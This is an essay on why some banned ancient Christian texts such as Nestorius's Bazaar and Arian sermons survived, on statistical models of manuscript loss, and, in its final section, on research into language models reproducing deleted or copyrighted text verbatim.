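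Driver and Hodgson wrote in 1925 as if the original manuscript were still at Kotchanes, but it had probably been lost by then. Pearse notes that the library at Urmia was destroyed in the First World War, and presumes that the patriarch's manuscript was too. His source for the loss is a 1963 monograph by Abramowski, which he knew only at second hand. In a blog post, *Nestorius again*, he treats the loss as certain and blames massacres by Turkish troops. Neither account includes an eyewitness or a date. If the manuscript was lost in the war, the book survived because of the hurried copying that began in 1889, about 25 years earlier.

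Each stage of transmission damaged the text in a different way. Driver and Hodgson checked the Syriac against passages that other ancient authors had quoted in Greek. They found few serious mistakes in those passages and judged the translation good of its kind. Bevan judges it more harshly, describing the Syriac as often garbled, with pronouns where a reader needs names.

The errors in the Syriac translation are sometimes serious. Greek can use two negatives where Syriac needs one, and in at least one place the translator seems to have kept both. As a result, Nestorius protests in Syriac that he has not denied "that Christ is not God", when the context requires "that Christ is God". The translator also wrote "revelation" instead of "growth" every time one disputed phrase came up, and changed the name Aethericus to Atticus.

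The Syriac can also correct the Greek. Where Nestorius quotes the Gospel of Luke, the Syriac names the right Gospel, but the surviving Greek names John. In another passage, the Greek has *hypostasis*, a technical word for an individual reality, and the Syriac has *prosopon*, roughly a person or outward presence. Driver and Hodgson prefer the Syriac there because Nestorius regularly used *prosopon*. This example is weaker than the first, since a translator who knew his usual wording might have changed the word to match it.

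Even the word "bazaar" in the English title of Nestorius's defence is disputed. The Greek title probably contained *pragmateia*, which can mean either business or a treatise, and Driver and Hodgson thought the Syriac translator had mistakenly chosen a word for merchandise. Abramowski answers that the Syriac word can also mean a treatise. If so, the mistake was Driver and Hodgson's, and the work has had the wrong English title for a century.

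Nestorius's friends may have changed the book more than his translator did. Abramowski argues that Nestorius wrote only the larger part, in which he defends himself against the charges made at Ephesus. The long opening dialogue is by someone else, whom Abramowski calls Pseudo-Nestorius and takes to be a Greek sympathiser in Constantinople. This person or his circle cut part of Nestorius's introduction to fit the dialogue in. Abramowski places the join between pages 125 and 126 of Bedjan's edition and finds further insertions, probably from the late fifth century, near the end.

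The main evidence for two authors is the vocabulary. In the defence, Nestorius says that Christ has two *hypostases*, one for each nature. The dialogue's author avoids the word when discussing Christ, with one surprising exception. Several leading scholars accepted Abramowski's division, but Luigi Scipioni argued that Nestorius wrote the dialogue himself during his first exile. A writer can change his terms over twenty years, so the vocabulary alone doesn't exclude Scipioni's view. Bevan (2011), in *Interpolations in the Syriac Translation of Nestorius' Liber Heraclidis*, also disputes the later insertions, and accepts only the prophecy about Rome as one.

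The question affects which beliefs historians can attribute to Nestorius. In 1962 the historian Milton Anastos argued that Nestorius had always been orthodox, citing as support a phrase about how the Word suffered in the humanity he had made his own. Abramowski assigns that phrase to Pseudo-Nestorius. If Abramowski is right, Anastos was partly defending an admirer who had written under Nestorius's name.

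### False and borrowed names

Nestorius did not put his own name in the title of his *Book of Heracleides*. The Syriac translator's preface describes Heracleides as a man from near Damascus, known for his honesty, who spoke the truth even before the emperor. The translator explains that Nestorius borrowed the name because many people hated his own and would have refused to read the book under it. The preface does not mention hiding the book from officials.

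Anyone who read past the disguised title would have known whose side the book took, because Nestorius argues his own case throughout the defence and one of the two speakers in the dialogue is called Nestorius. The disguise might still have helped an owner if someone hurriedly searched their shelves for a forbidden name, but there is no record of this happening. In Persia the disguise served no purpose, and the Syriac heading names "my lord Nestorius" as the book's author.

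A false name protected a text better when nothing in the text identified its author. John Chrysostom, archbishop of Constantinople a generation before Nestorius, was among the most admired preachers in the Greek church, and copyists credited him with hundreds of sermons that he never gave. One of them, on a verse from the Letter to the Hebrews, is by Nestorius. Scholars recognised it because Nestorius's opponents had quoted parts of it under his name. The manuscripts that credit it to Chrysostom supply the complete text.

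The *Incomplete Commentary on Matthew* was even more successful under Chrysostom's name. An unknown Arian wrote it in Latin, probably in the fifth century. Medieval readers took it for a translation from Chrysostom, and Thomas Aquinas quoted it repeatedly in his thirteenth-century collection of comments on the Gospels. In the sixteenth century, Erasmus pointed out that its theology could not be Chrysostom's. Some copyists had already noticed this and removed the most openly Arian passages. Others left them in, so modern readers can tell what the author believed.

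Nobody knows who first attributed the commentary to Chrysostom, or whether that person meant to protect it. A copyist with an anonymous book on Matthew might honestly have guessed that it was by the most famous preacher on Matthew. The real author's name has never been recovered, but most of what he wrote about Matthew remained in use for a thousand years.

### Margins and reused parchment

Supporters of Nicaea preserved Arius's words by quoting him. Other Arian texts survive in the margins of Paris lat. 8907, a fifth-century Latin collection of works defending the Nicene creed. *Les scolies ariennes du 'Parisinus latinus 8907'* (Gryson and Gilissen, 1980) describes how several people filled the margins of about 55 pages with these texts. The main text is in a formal book hand, while the marginal notes are in a quicker, everyday script that is hard to read.

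Part of the main text is the record of a council at Aquileia, in northern Italy, where Bishop Ambrose of Milan and his allies condemned two bishops as Arians on 3 September 381. This is the earliest church council for which detailed minutes survive, and most of what historians know about it depends on this one manuscript. The notes in the margins present the other side, with a commentary on the minutes by the Arian bishop Maximinus and fragments by Palladius, one of the two condemned bishops. The modern edition, *Scolies ariennes*, prints pieces of Palladius's reply to a work by Ambrose and part of a defence of the men condemned at Aquileia. Maximinus also copied out a letter by Bishop Auxentius about the life and faith of Ulfila, the missionary who translated the Bible into Gothic. The letter is among the best sources for Ulfila, and it would be unknown if somebody had trimmed the margins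 or if only a copy of the main text had survived.

A sixth-century manuscript in the cathedral library at Verona, which has notes in its margins, preserved an Arian sermon under the name of an orthodox bishop, Maximus of Turin. Librarians knew the manuscript as a copy of Maximus's sermons, and scholars in Rome used it for their 1784 edition of his works. C. H. Turner, in *An Arian Sermon from a MS in the Chapter Library of Verona*, recognised that one of the sermons could not be his. Its preacher calls people who say that the Father and the Son are equal "heretics", and asks how a servant could be equal to his master. Turner called the Arian literature that survives in perfect condition "scanty indeed", and listed only a handful of Latin examples. One is another sermon, which editors print among Augustine's works because he wrote a reply to it. Damp had damaged the Verona manuscript so badly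 that, near the end, at most a third of each page was easy to read.

The sermon probably survived because people who agreed with it made and used the manuscript. The damage came from damp, not from censors. *Notes on the Gothic Bible* (1962) counts 24 sermons in the manuscript by the Arian bishop Maximinus, most of them with short marginal notes in Gothic that give the subject and are said to be as old as the Latin text. The Goths who ruled Italy in the early sixth century belonged to a church that rejected the Nicene creed, so the person most likely to write a Gothic heading beside an Arian sermon was a priest who meant to preach it. Turner, who dated the sermon to the second half of the fourth century, thought instead that a Catholic scribe had copied it "blindly" two centuries later, without noticing what it taught.

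Other Gothic texts survive in palimpsests, which are parchments that people scraped or washed clean to write on again. Traces of the old ink often remain, and chemicals or special lighting can make them readable. The best-known example is the *Skeireins*, a Gothic commentary on the Gospel of John. Németh's *Gothic* describes it as a translation of a work by Theodore of Heraclea, a fourth-century Arian bishop, and as the most important source for the Gothic language after Ulfila's Bible. Scribes in northern Italy copied it in the first half of the sixth century. In the seventh, monks at the abbey of Bobbio wrote the acts of the Council of Chalcedon over it. Three of the leaves are now in the Vatican and the rest in Milan.

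Thrift is enough to explain why the monks wrote an orthodox text over a heretical one. Parchment was expensive, and monks commonly reused old books that nobody at the abbey could read or needed any more. Gothic rule in Italy had ended in the 550s, and a book in Gothic would have been little use at Bobbio a century later. For the same copy of the acts of Chalcedon, the monks also scraped the letters of Fronto, who had taught rhetoric to the emperor Marcus Aurelius and whom no church council had condemned. A monk who wanted to censor the Gothic book would have done better to burn it, as the emperors had ordered, since scraping it left enough ink for scholars to read.

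Palimpsests still turn up. In 2009 a researcher found a folded sheet of parchment in the archive of the basilica of San Petronio in Bologna. *Una recente scoperta* (Finazzi and Tornaghi, 2017) identifies the upper text as part of Augustine's *City of God*. The text underneath is in Gothic, is full of quotations from the Bible, and contains Gothic words that were previously unknown. A volume of studies by Auer, De Vaan and colleagues includes an edition by Carla Falluomini.

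The Bologna sheet is much better evidence for Gothic vocabulary than for doctrine. *The Gothic palimpsest of Bologna* (2017) describes the text as probably one or two sermons, and examines how far it supports the usual view that the Goths were Homoians, who held that the Son is like the Father without saying that the two share one substance. Its string of biblical quotations is poor evidence on this point, because supporters and opponents of Nicaea quoted the same Bible. The sheet is labelled "Arian" mostly because it is in Gothic. The *Skeireins* is more helpful. Its author says that people owe the Son honour like the Father's but not equal to it, which a defender of Nicaea would hardly have written. Scholars still disagree about whether Theodore wrote the original and about how much else in it is distinctively Arian.

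## Why do some banned texts survive while most ancient texts are lost?

Only a few dozen quoted lines of Arius's *Thalia* survive, while most of Nestorius's defence of himself is extant. Emperors had condemned both men's books, so condemnation alone cannot explain the difference. It also cannot explain the loss of so much ancient literature that no emperor objected to. A text's survival depended largely on how many copies existed, whether a single disaster could destroy them all, and whether scribes kept making new ones.

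### Copies that share a fate

Suppose a book exists in 200 copies, each with a 98% chance of perishing over some long period. If the losses are independent, the chance that all 200 perish is 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 1.8%, so the book has about a 98% chance of surviving in at least one copy. If all 200 copies sit in one library, and the library has a 98% chance of burning down, the book has only a 2% chance of surviving. The average number of surviving copies is four in both cases.

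Most real books fall in between. If the 200 copies are divided equally among ten libraries, and each library has a 2% chance of escaping and otherwise burns completely, the book survives with probability 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%, because it has only ten separate chances. An imperial law exposed copies hundreds of miles apart to the same risk, at least where officials enforced it, but a Syriac translation in Persia did not share that risk.

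Medieval romances offer some evidence that a second language protects a story. In *Saved in translation?*, Kestemont, Karsdorp and colleagues (2026) studied tales of knights written in French and Dutch between about 1150 and 1450. They identified 38 stories that existed in both languages, usually because a Dutch writer had translated a French text. They estimate that there were originally at least 57, with a wide interval of 45 to 165. Most of the missing cases are French stories whose Dutch version has disappeared. They found much less evidence of stories that disappeared from both languages, which they attribute to the extra protection of having two versions.

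Simple arithmetic also suggests that translation helped stories survive. If half the texts in each of two languages were lost independently, about a quarter of the stories they shared would be lost from both. But translators may have preferred stories that were already popular and so had more copies, in which case translation wouldn't fully explain why those stories survived.

### Copying against loss

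So far the number of copies has been fixed at the start. To allow for scribes who keep making new ones, researchers use a birth-death model, which mathematicians developed to describe how populations grow and shrink. Michael Weitzman applied it to manuscripts in the 1980s. In a short time Δt, each manuscript has a probability λΔt of being copied and μΔt of perishing, where λ is the copying rate and μ is the loss rate.

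The chance that a text dies out follows from a short argument. Let q be the probability that a text with a single copy eventually disappears. The first thing to happen to that copy is either its loss, with probability μ/(λ+μ), or the making of a second copy, with probability λ/(λ+μ). In the second case there are two manuscripts, and the text disappears only if the descendants of both die out, which has probability q². Therefore

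q = μ/(λ+μ) + [λ/(λ+μ)] × q²

This equation has two solutions, q = 1 and q = μ/λ, and the smaller one is the correct probability. If λ is greater than μ, a text with n copies dies out with probability

(μ/λ)ⁿ

If λ is equal to μ or smaller, the text is certain to die out eventually, however many copies it has.

Suppose that an average manuscript lasts a century and that scribes copy it twice in that time, so that λ = 2 and μ = 1 per century. A text with one copy has an even chance of disappearing. With ten copies, the chance is 1 in 1,024.

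Suppose a condemned book has 100 copies. One emperor burns 90 of them but lets scribes go on copying the other ten. The book has only about a 0.1% chance of dying out. Another emperor burns nothing but stops all copying. Each manuscript then lasts at least t centuries with probability e⁻ᵗ, so the chance that all 100 have gone by that time is (1 − e⁻ᵗ)¹⁰⁰. That is about 51% after 500 years and 99.5% after 1,000. If an emperor did both, the book would have an even chance of being gone after about 270 years, a little over two centuries sooner than if he had only stopped the copying.

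This suggests that a ban on copying can do more damage than a large fire, but only if it is very effective. If the ban reduces the copying rate from 2 to 0.9, extinction is eventually certain in the model, but the chance that it happens within 1,000 years is below 1%. If the rate falls to 0.5, that chance is about 71%. Theodosius II's law of 435 forbade copying, but his successors would have had to enforce it for centuries to eliminate Nestorius's books this way.

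Burning is more likely to destroy a text completely when the text is new. If officials find the author's manuscript before anyone has copied it, they can burn the only copy.

The formula also assumes that the number of copies can grow without limit. *Lost Manuscripts and Extinct Texts* (2022), an early computer simulation of medieval copying, instead slows copying as the number of manuscripts nears a ceiling. With a ceiling, even a popular text would eventually die out by chance, but if the ceiling is high, this could take far longer than people have been writing books.

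### Estimating what has disappeared

The model is hard to apply because nobody recorded the copying and loss rates. In 2005 John Cisne, an earth scientist at Cornell University, tried to estimate them by treating manuscripts like fossils. He counted, century by century, the surviving parchment copies of four technical works by the English monk Bede (died 735), including the standard medieval textbook on calculating dates. He then looked for the rates that best reproduced the copies' ages, assuming that copying slowed as demand was met.

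Cisne found that manuscripts of these works were roughly 15 to 30 times as likely to be copied as destroyed, and that half of any group of copies would last between four and nine centuries. At those rates, a text that started with one copy had a surprisingly low chance of dying out, at most about 7%. He checked this against a list of 35 mostly non-technical works that Bede drew up in 731. At 7%, two or three of them should have disappeared, and three have.

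The historian Declercq replied later that year, in *Comment on “How Science Survived”*, that Cisne had badly underestimated the losses. Cisne's figures implied just under 300 copies of the textbook in the ninth century, but Declercq counted about 880 cathedrals and monasteries in the Carolingian empire alone, many of which owned several copies of such a basic book. He also cited library lists showing that one of 109 books listed at Bruges in the thirteenth century survives, as do 14 of 232 listed at Egmond abbey.

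Declercq also thought that constant loss rates made no sense for manuscripts, and cited *How Science Survived* (Gilman and Glaze, 2005), a commentary published alongside Cisne's article. One reason is script reform, which made books in older handwriting hard to read in the ninth century. Most of them disappeared while schools were ordering new ones. The number of surviving manuscripts would therefore climb steeply and level off whatever the true loss rate was. This is the most damaging objection, because it makes Cisne's close fit to the data weak support for his rates. His sample also cannot represent books in general, because it comes from a textbook that schools used for centuries. Bede's list of 35 works is better evidence because he wrote it before the losses happened, but it still concerns one revered author.

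Kestemont, Karsdorp and colleagues (2022), in *Forgotten Books*, avoided estimating rates altogether. They borrowed a method that ecologists use to estimate how many species a survey has missed. Each work counts as a species, and each surviving manuscript counts as one sighting of it. If many works survive in only one manuscript, it is likely that many others survive in none. The estimate, called Chao1, uses the number of works with one surviving manuscript, f₁, the number with two, f₂, and the total number of manuscripts, n:

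lost works ≥ [(n − 1)/n] × f₁² / (2f₂)

The study covered heroic and chivalric stories in six languages. It found 799 works in 3,648 manuscripts. Of these works, 326 survive in only one manuscript and 143 in only two. The formula gives 326² / (2 × 143), or about 372 lost works. That means there were at least 1,170 works, of which 68% survive. A related calculation suggests that only 9% of the manuscripts survive.

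| Language | Works known | Manuscripts known | Works surviving (estimate) | Manuscripts surviving (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 69 | 176 | 39% | 5% |
| Dutch | 75 | 167 | 49% | 8% |
| French | 222 | 1,473 | 54% | 5% |
| Icelandic | 117 | 295 | 77% | 17% |
| German | 128 | 1,088 | 79% | 15% |
| Irish | 188 | 449 | 81% | 19% |

Because Chao1 gives a minimum for the number of lost works, these percentages are best read as maximums.

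Kestemont and colleagues suggest that Irish and Icelandic literature survived well partly because copies were spread more evenly across works. For example, if ten works had ten copies each and 90% of all copies perished at random, between six and seven works would survive on average. If one work had 91 copies and the other nine had one each, the average would be about two. French literature was closer to the second case, with a few widely copied works and many that were hardly copied at all. A condemned book with few readers would have been as vulnerable as those rare French works, even if no official had ever looked for it.

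Camps, Randon-Furling and Godreau (2026), in *On the transmission of texts*, returned to the birth-death model with data on about 2,000 manuscripts of French chivalric stories. They simulated 250 years in which scribes copied manuscripts, followed by 250 years in which manuscripts could only be lost. They then searched for copying and loss rates that produced features similar to those in the real data, such as the number of surviving copies and the shape of their family trees.

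The researchers did this for three versions of history. With constant rates, 42% of works and 1.4% of manuscripts survive. If a work is most popular when new and scribes gradually lose interest, the figures are 66% and 4.4%. If a catastrophe destroys half of all copies midway through the copying period, they are 48% and 3.3%. The researchers refitted the rates for each version, so a lower everyday loss rate made up for the sudden destruction in the last one. Its figures therefore don't show that a catastrophe helps texts survive.

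In all three versions, scribes copied a manuscript between two and three times in its average lifetime. Half of the manuscripts perished within about 20 to 35 years, whereas Cisne estimated several centuries. The difference between textbooks and romances alone can't explain such a wide gap, which shows how poorly anyone knows these rates.

Of the works that eventually disappeared, half were gone within about 40 years. More works survive in the version with high early popularity because they spend less time with only a few copies. A ban on a book that had already circulated for decades would come after the years when it was most likely to be lost.

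These estimates have weaknesses. When Camps and colleagues applied Chao1 to their own simulated manuscripts, it estimated that 87% to 90% of works survived, up to twice the true figure. But the simulation rarely produces the enormous successes found in real literature, so Chao1 may do better on real data than this test suggests. *Why Do Older Books Survive (Sometimes)?*, by Godreau, Moins and colleagues, describes another problem. At the loss rates they inferred from the dates of French manuscripts, a book made in 1450 would be 15 times as likely to survive as one made in 1300. To leave as many books from around 1300 as survive today, scribes would then have had to copy most manuscripts several times a year.

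Godreau and colleagues' solution is to divide manuscripts into two kinds. Plain working copies pass from hand to hand, so scribes copy them often and they wear out quickly. Expensive library copies last much longer, but few people copy from them. They have only tested an extreme case, in which library copies never perish and nobody copies them. The distinction is still useful for banned books, because a ban could eliminate the working copies while a single library copy stayed on a shelf for centuries. The text would then depend on someone eventually copying that volume, as Oshana did with Nestorius's book in 1889.

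### Does suppression fail?

A burned history that still survived in Tacitus's day has since been lost, apart from a few fragments. He had cited it as proof that banning a book is futile or even helps it, a claim people often make.

The claim usually rests on banned texts that can still be read, which is an example of survivorship bias, the error of judging a whole group by the members that remain. If officials had burned every copy of a minor theologian's work and nobody had quoted it, modern historians might not know that the theologian existed. The most successful bans are therefore the most likely to be missing from the evidence.

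A condemned book may have disappeared for reasons other than the ban. An earlier version of the Camps study, *On the Transmission of Texts* (2025), cites an average loss of about 25% of manuscripts per century in western Europe, based on medieval library catalogues. At that rate, a copy made in Nestorius's lifetime would have had about a 1% chance of lasting until now, even without the emperor's ban. The true rate varied a great deal, and ordinary copies probably did worse, because catalogues mostly describe libraries that looked after their books.

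Photius, a scholar in ninth-century Constantinople, wrote reviews of the books he had read, and these show how much could be lost through neglect. History of Information's *Photius's Bibliotheca, the First Byzantine Encylopedia* quotes the classicists Reynolds and Wilson, who count 33 historians among the authors he reviewed. The works of about 20 of them are now lost. These books had already survived until the ninth century, so the losses among ancient histories as a whole must have been heavier. Treadgold (1978), in *Photius on the Transmission of Texts*, discusses a book by the mathematician Nicomachus about the theological meaning of numbers. Photius thought it a waste of time. It was rare when he read it, and no copy exists today.

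History for Atheists' *The Lost Books of Photios' Bibliotheca* (2017) points out that the Theodosian Code contains no ban on philosophers' books or on classical literature in general. This is a good reason not to blame Christian emperors for most of the losses, but it doesn't rule out their responsibility for some, because the orders to burn Porphyry's work were issued separately from the Code.

The best argument that condemnation can help a book survive is that opponents of Arius and Eunomius preserved their words by quoting them in refutations. But people write refutations in response to controversy, with or without a ban. Basil answered Eunomius in the 360s, about thirty years before Arcadius ordered Eunomian books burned. The opponents also chose which passages to keep. A quoted work may therefore have been more likely to leave some trace than an obscure book that nobody attacked, but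 less likely to survive whole than a book that people wanted to read and were free to copy.

Evidence from a later period also suggests that censorship can work. Becker, Pino and Vidal-Robert (2021), in *Freedom of the Press?*, assembled data on the books that the Catholic Church banned during the Counter-Reformation, its campaign against Protestantism. In a 2022 summary they conclude that the Church succeeded in its main aim of suppressing dissent, but lost creative minds as a result. The Church could watch printers more easily than private scribes, so its success is little evidence of how well Roman emperors' bans worked, but it does show that bans don't always fail. Authors who fear a ban may also never write the book, and counts of surviving manuscripts can't measure that effect.

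### Telling a ban from neglect

To measure a ban's effect, a historian would have to compare condemned books with uncondemned books of similar age, language, subject and popularity. Both groups should come from a list written before most of the losses, as Photius's was, because a list of surviving books would repeat the survivorship bias.

Popularity is the hardest factor to match when comparing banned books with unbanned ones. Emperors were more likely to ban books that people were reading, and those books would have had more copies than average. Even if banned and unbanned books survived equally often, the bans might have done considerable harm, because the banned books should otherwise have survived more often.

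The 2025 version of the Camps study compares French and English library catalogues. In France, where many church libraries lasted until the Revolution and then passed into national collections, 72% of the listed manuscripts have disappeared. In England, where the Dissolution of the monasteries broke up the libraries in the sixteenth century, the figure is 91%, so about three times as large a share survived in France. The two countries differed in other ways, but the Dissolution plausibly caused much of the gap, and a book could disappear with its library without anyone banning it.

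Nestorius's works allow a rougher version of this test, because the ban did not reach Persia. His defence survives only in Syriac. This may be because of the ban, but it may also be because the Church of the East honoured Nestorius and had reasons to copy him that Greek monks lacked. Even so, most of the Syriac translations on Ebedjesu's list have been lost, and Roman law cannot have caused that.

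Dates can also help distinguish burning, bans on copying, and neglect. A thorough burning should remove most older copies from one region at about the same time. An effective ban on copying should leave a gap in newer copies, while similar unbanned books continue to be copied. Neglect would usually be more gradual and would affect comparable books whether or not they were condemned. When no manuscripts survive, the last known reader shows roughly how long the work lasted at a minimum. If Evagrius did read Nestorius, some of those books still existed about 150 years after the law of 435, although burning may have left so few copies that neglect could then eliminate them.

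For most condemned works of late antiquity, historians have too few manuscripts and dates to run these tests, so they can't say whether the *Thalia* would have survived if Constantine had ignored it. A baseline for Christian writing of the period would at least show how often comparable works disappeared without a ban. According to Popular Science's *60% of medieval knight tales lost to time*, Camps and his collaborators have made a first attempt at modelling texts by the Church Fathers, the early Christian writers whom the church approved of.

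## Can a model reproduce the exact words of documents it was never trained on?

When researchers delete chosen passages from a small language model's corpus and train a new model from scratch, the new model often still produces those passages. So far the explanations have been ordinary. Either other documents contained nearly the same words, or the words followed a pattern that was easy to continue. Historians can't run a similar test to find out what would have happened without Constantine's edict.

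### Deleting passages and training again

Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues ran the main experiment in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025). They trained four models, ranging from about 350 million to 2.8 billion weights, on the same 33.6 billion tokens of web pages. All four had the same design as GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019.

The researchers then took the first 50 tokens of every document in the corpus, gave each model the first 25 and checked whether it continued with exactly the next 25. Each model always output the most probable next token, so each passage either passed or failed. The smallest model completed 76,648 passages correctly and the largest 175,813.

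Next, they deleted those passages from the corpus. The weakest filter deleted a stretch of text only if it matched all 50 tokens of a listed passage. Stronger filters deleted any 50-token stretch that shared 20, 10 or 5 consecutive tokens with any listed passage. For each filter, they trained a model from scratch on the remaining text and repeated the test. The table gives the share of listed passages that these models still completed word for word.

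| Overlap that triggers deletion | Corpus deleted (approx.) | 350M weights | 774M | 1.6B | 2.8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 50 tokens | 0.05% | 47.9% | 40.1% | 40.1% | 40.7% |
| Any 20 in a row | 0.6% | 9.8% | 9.2% | 8.0% | 8.7% |
| Any 10 in a row | 1.6% | 4.0% | 3.0% | 2.6% | 2.5% |
| Any 5 in a row | 31% | 1.8% | 1.3% | 1.1% | 1.0% |

After the exact filter, the new model with 1.6 billion weights could still complete about 61,000 of 151,598 passages. The strongest filter, which matched runs of five tokens, reduced that to about 1,650 but deleted far too much text. It removed more than 10 billion tokens, although the listed passages came to only 7.6 million, or 0.02% of the corpus. A 50-token passage contains 46 five-token runs, so the list held up to seven million of them, and many must have been everyday phrases. The 10-token filter was a much better compromise because it stopped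 about 97% of the completions and deleted less than 2% of the corpus.

Liu and colleagues listed only passages that the first model had already completed, and models mostly complete text that appears repeatedly in their training data. A private letter that appeared once would rarely have made the list, so the 40% figure is not the chance that a model will reproduce any given deleted document.

In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) repeated the weakest version of the test on a newer model design with a larger corpus. They picked 1,000 passages that OLMo 2, an open model with 1.5 billion weights, had completed. They then replaced every exact copy of them in the training data with other text and trained the model again on 210 billion tokens. The same training run included nine other experiments, so they also checked that none of these had put a passage back. The retrained model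 completed 74.4% of the passages.

Even the missing quarter can't all be attributed to the deletion, because the original model's completions of these passages also fluctuated during training. The rate may be higher than in the earlier experiment because a corpus six times as large can contain more near-duplicates. Bordt and Pawelczyk did not test this explanation with stronger filters. The examples they print are a software licence and an advertisement for a genealogy site, which are kinds of text that many websites carry with small changes.

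### What the remaining passages were

The Sixth Amendment to the US Constitution, for example, survived the exact filter because other pages in the corpus quoted it slightly differently. One replaced "speedy and public" with an ellipsis, and another dropped a comma and a capital letter. Any such difference defeats a filter that requires all 50 tokens to match.

Much of the rest was boilerplate. A website about surnames used the same paragraph for many families, with questions about the family's origin and coat of arms. If a filter deletes only the paragraph about the McSweeneys, the model can still learn the wording from the other families' pages and copy "McSweeney" from the prompt. The 20-token filter missed templates in which the changing words came up often. On one site, every page repeated its topic's name so often that two pages on different topics would hardly ever share 20 tokens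 in a row.

Most of what remained after the strongest filter was patterns, such as the alphabet, the ten times table or a calendar of consecutive days. A numbered list of American presidents with their terms of office also remained. The list isn't quite a pattern, but a model that has learned the names and dates elsewhere can produce the exact wording, because the format determines how they are written.

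Liu and colleagues checked this shift towards patterns in three ways. They tested whether the original GPT-2 could complete the leftover passages, and whether a model trained on a separate part of the web data could complete them. They also asked Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to judge whether each passage continued a pattern. All three measures rose as the filters became stronger. The first two are imperfect because other web data might contain near-duplicates of the passages.

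They found no case in which a model composed a deleted passage that neither similar text nor a recognisable pattern could account for. The evidence for this is good but thin. Searching the whole corpus for near-duplicates took so much computation that they did it for only a few randomly chosen passages, of which they show six. Every search found near-duplicates, but a handful of searches can't rule out rare exceptions among tens of thousands of passages. The models were also small, and a larger one might be better at guessing, although the largest models they tested did not complete a noticeably greater share of passages than the middle-sized ones.

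### Why a near-duplicate is enough

Because the chance of a whole ending is the product of its tokens' probabilities, a modest gain on each token can make an enormous difference. Researchers measure a model's uncertainty about a token in bits. If the model gives the correct token a probability of 1/2, the uncertainty is 1 bit, and if it gives 1/4, the uncertainty is 2 bits. When the correct tokens of an ending k tokens long average h bits each, the chance of sampling the whole ending is

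P(ending) = 2^(−k × h)

Suppose a passage has a 25-token ending and the model has learned nothing like it. If the model's loss on the ending averages 2 bits per token, the chance of sampling the ending is 2⁻⁵⁰, or about 1 in 10¹⁵. If the corpus contains a near-duplicate that the model has learned well, the average might fall to 0.05 bits, which raises the chance to 2^(−1.25), or about 42%. If that loss is spread evenly, each correct token has a probability of about 97%, so a model that always picks its most probable token, as in Liu and colleagues' test, will produce the ending every time.

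The near-duplicate doesn't have to be right everywhere. If it has a different word at one point, and the model gives the correct word there a probability of only 10%, the chance of the whole ending is still about 4%. Several near-duplicates with mistakes in different places make the correct ending more likely. If ten copies have one wrong word each, all in different places, then at every point at least nine have the correct word, and the model will tend to favour it. An editor can similarly restore a lost original from faulty manuscripts by following the majority wherever one copy differs.

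In *Mosaic Memory*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024) measured how much altered copies of a text together contribute to a model's memorization of it. They generated 100 artificial sequences of 100 tokens and inserted each one ten times into a different out-of-copyright book. They trained a model with 1.3 billion weights on the books, then used a statistical test to tell the inserted sequences from 100 similar ones they had left out. A score of 0.5 on this test means guessing, and 1 means perfect accuracy.

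Ten exact copies of a sequence scored 0.90, and a single copy scored 0.59. One exact copy and nine versions with four tokens replaced scored 0.87. When the altered versions had 32 tokens replaced, about a third of the sequence, the score was still 0.68. The test detects traces of a sequence in the model, which is easier than getting the model to write the sequence out, and artificial sequences may behave differently from real prose. Still, these results suggest that a developer who deletes the exact copies but leaves the altered ones may remove very little.

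Altered copies are also common. Shilov and colleagues searched The Pile, a large public training corpus, and found that almost 30% of its repeated sequences also had a near-duplicate that differed by four tokens or fewer. These arise by accident when people repost, quote or retype text. Liu and colleagues found that someone could also deliberately put a deleted text back in a disguised form that a search for shared n-grams would miss.

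### Does a near-duplicate count as training data?

In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper and colleagues dispute the claim that models can complete text they were not trained on. They count a passage as part of the training data if the corpus contains anything within a few edits of it. By that standard, the Sixth Amendment remained in Liu and colleagues' corpus. This definition better describes what the model learned from, but it means that anyone deleting a text must find every version within those few edits.

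If models could easily produce long passages by guesswork, a verbatim completion would not prove that a model was trained on the text. Cooper and colleagues tested this with a version of OLMo 2 that has 32 billion weights, using 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and 5,000 from articles dated after its training ended. When they asked for the next 10 tokens, the model was exactly right for about 7.5% of the training passages and 1.8% of the later ones, so roughly a quarter of the apparent memorisation of short endings could have been prediction. When they asked for 50 tokens, it was right for 0.7% of the training passages and only one later passage, which turned out not to be new text.

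Books give a similar result. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested Meta's Llama 3.1 models on novels published after the models were trained. For one of these, *Great Big Beautiful Life*, the models had at most about a 1 in 10¹⁵ chance of reproducing the 50-token ending of any passage, apart from the copyright notice and some popular quotations.

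The same study tested Phi 4, whose developers did not train it on whole in-copyright books. Given passages from Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*, Phi 4 could reproduce text at only four places. One was a quotation from the King James Bible and another came from a 2004 speech by Barack Obama. Both are all over the internet, so Phi 4 almost certainly learned them there. Someone who tested only those four places might accuse its developers of using Coates's book. But Phi 4 could not reproduce Coates's own sentences, which is good evidence that leaving a book out of the training data keeps a model from reproducing it.

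Quotations can also mislead researchers, because a book published after a model was trained may quote older text that the model has memorised. Cooper and colleagues wanted to use *Sunrise on the Reaping*, a novel that appeared after Llama 3.1's training, as an example of text the model could not have memorised. The novel repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's poem "The Raven", so they had to remove the quotations before using the rest for comparison.

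### How much of whole books can models reproduce?

The experiments so far concern short passages. The study that tested Phi 4 also measured how much of 200 books was memorised by 14 models whose weights anyone can download. The researchers divided each book into overlapping 100-token windows and counted the second half of a window as reproducible if the model had at least a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing it exactly from the first half. That requires an average probability of about 87% for each of the 50 tokens.

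Most models had memorised very little of most books. The main exception was Llama 3.1 70B, which has 70 billion weights. By this measure, it could reproduce about 96% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and nearly all of George Orwell's *1984*. It had memorised about 49% of Paulo Coelho's *The Alchemist*, while similar-sized models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba had memorised about 4% and 6%. The memorised share of the fantasy novel *Sandman Slim* stayed below 0.4% at every threshold the researchers report.

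Averages hide these differences. Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce only about 0.6% of randomly chosen passages from Books3, the pirated collection that supplied the 200 books. A developer could truthfully report that figure, but J. K. Rowling couldn't use it to tell how much of her own work the model can reproduce.

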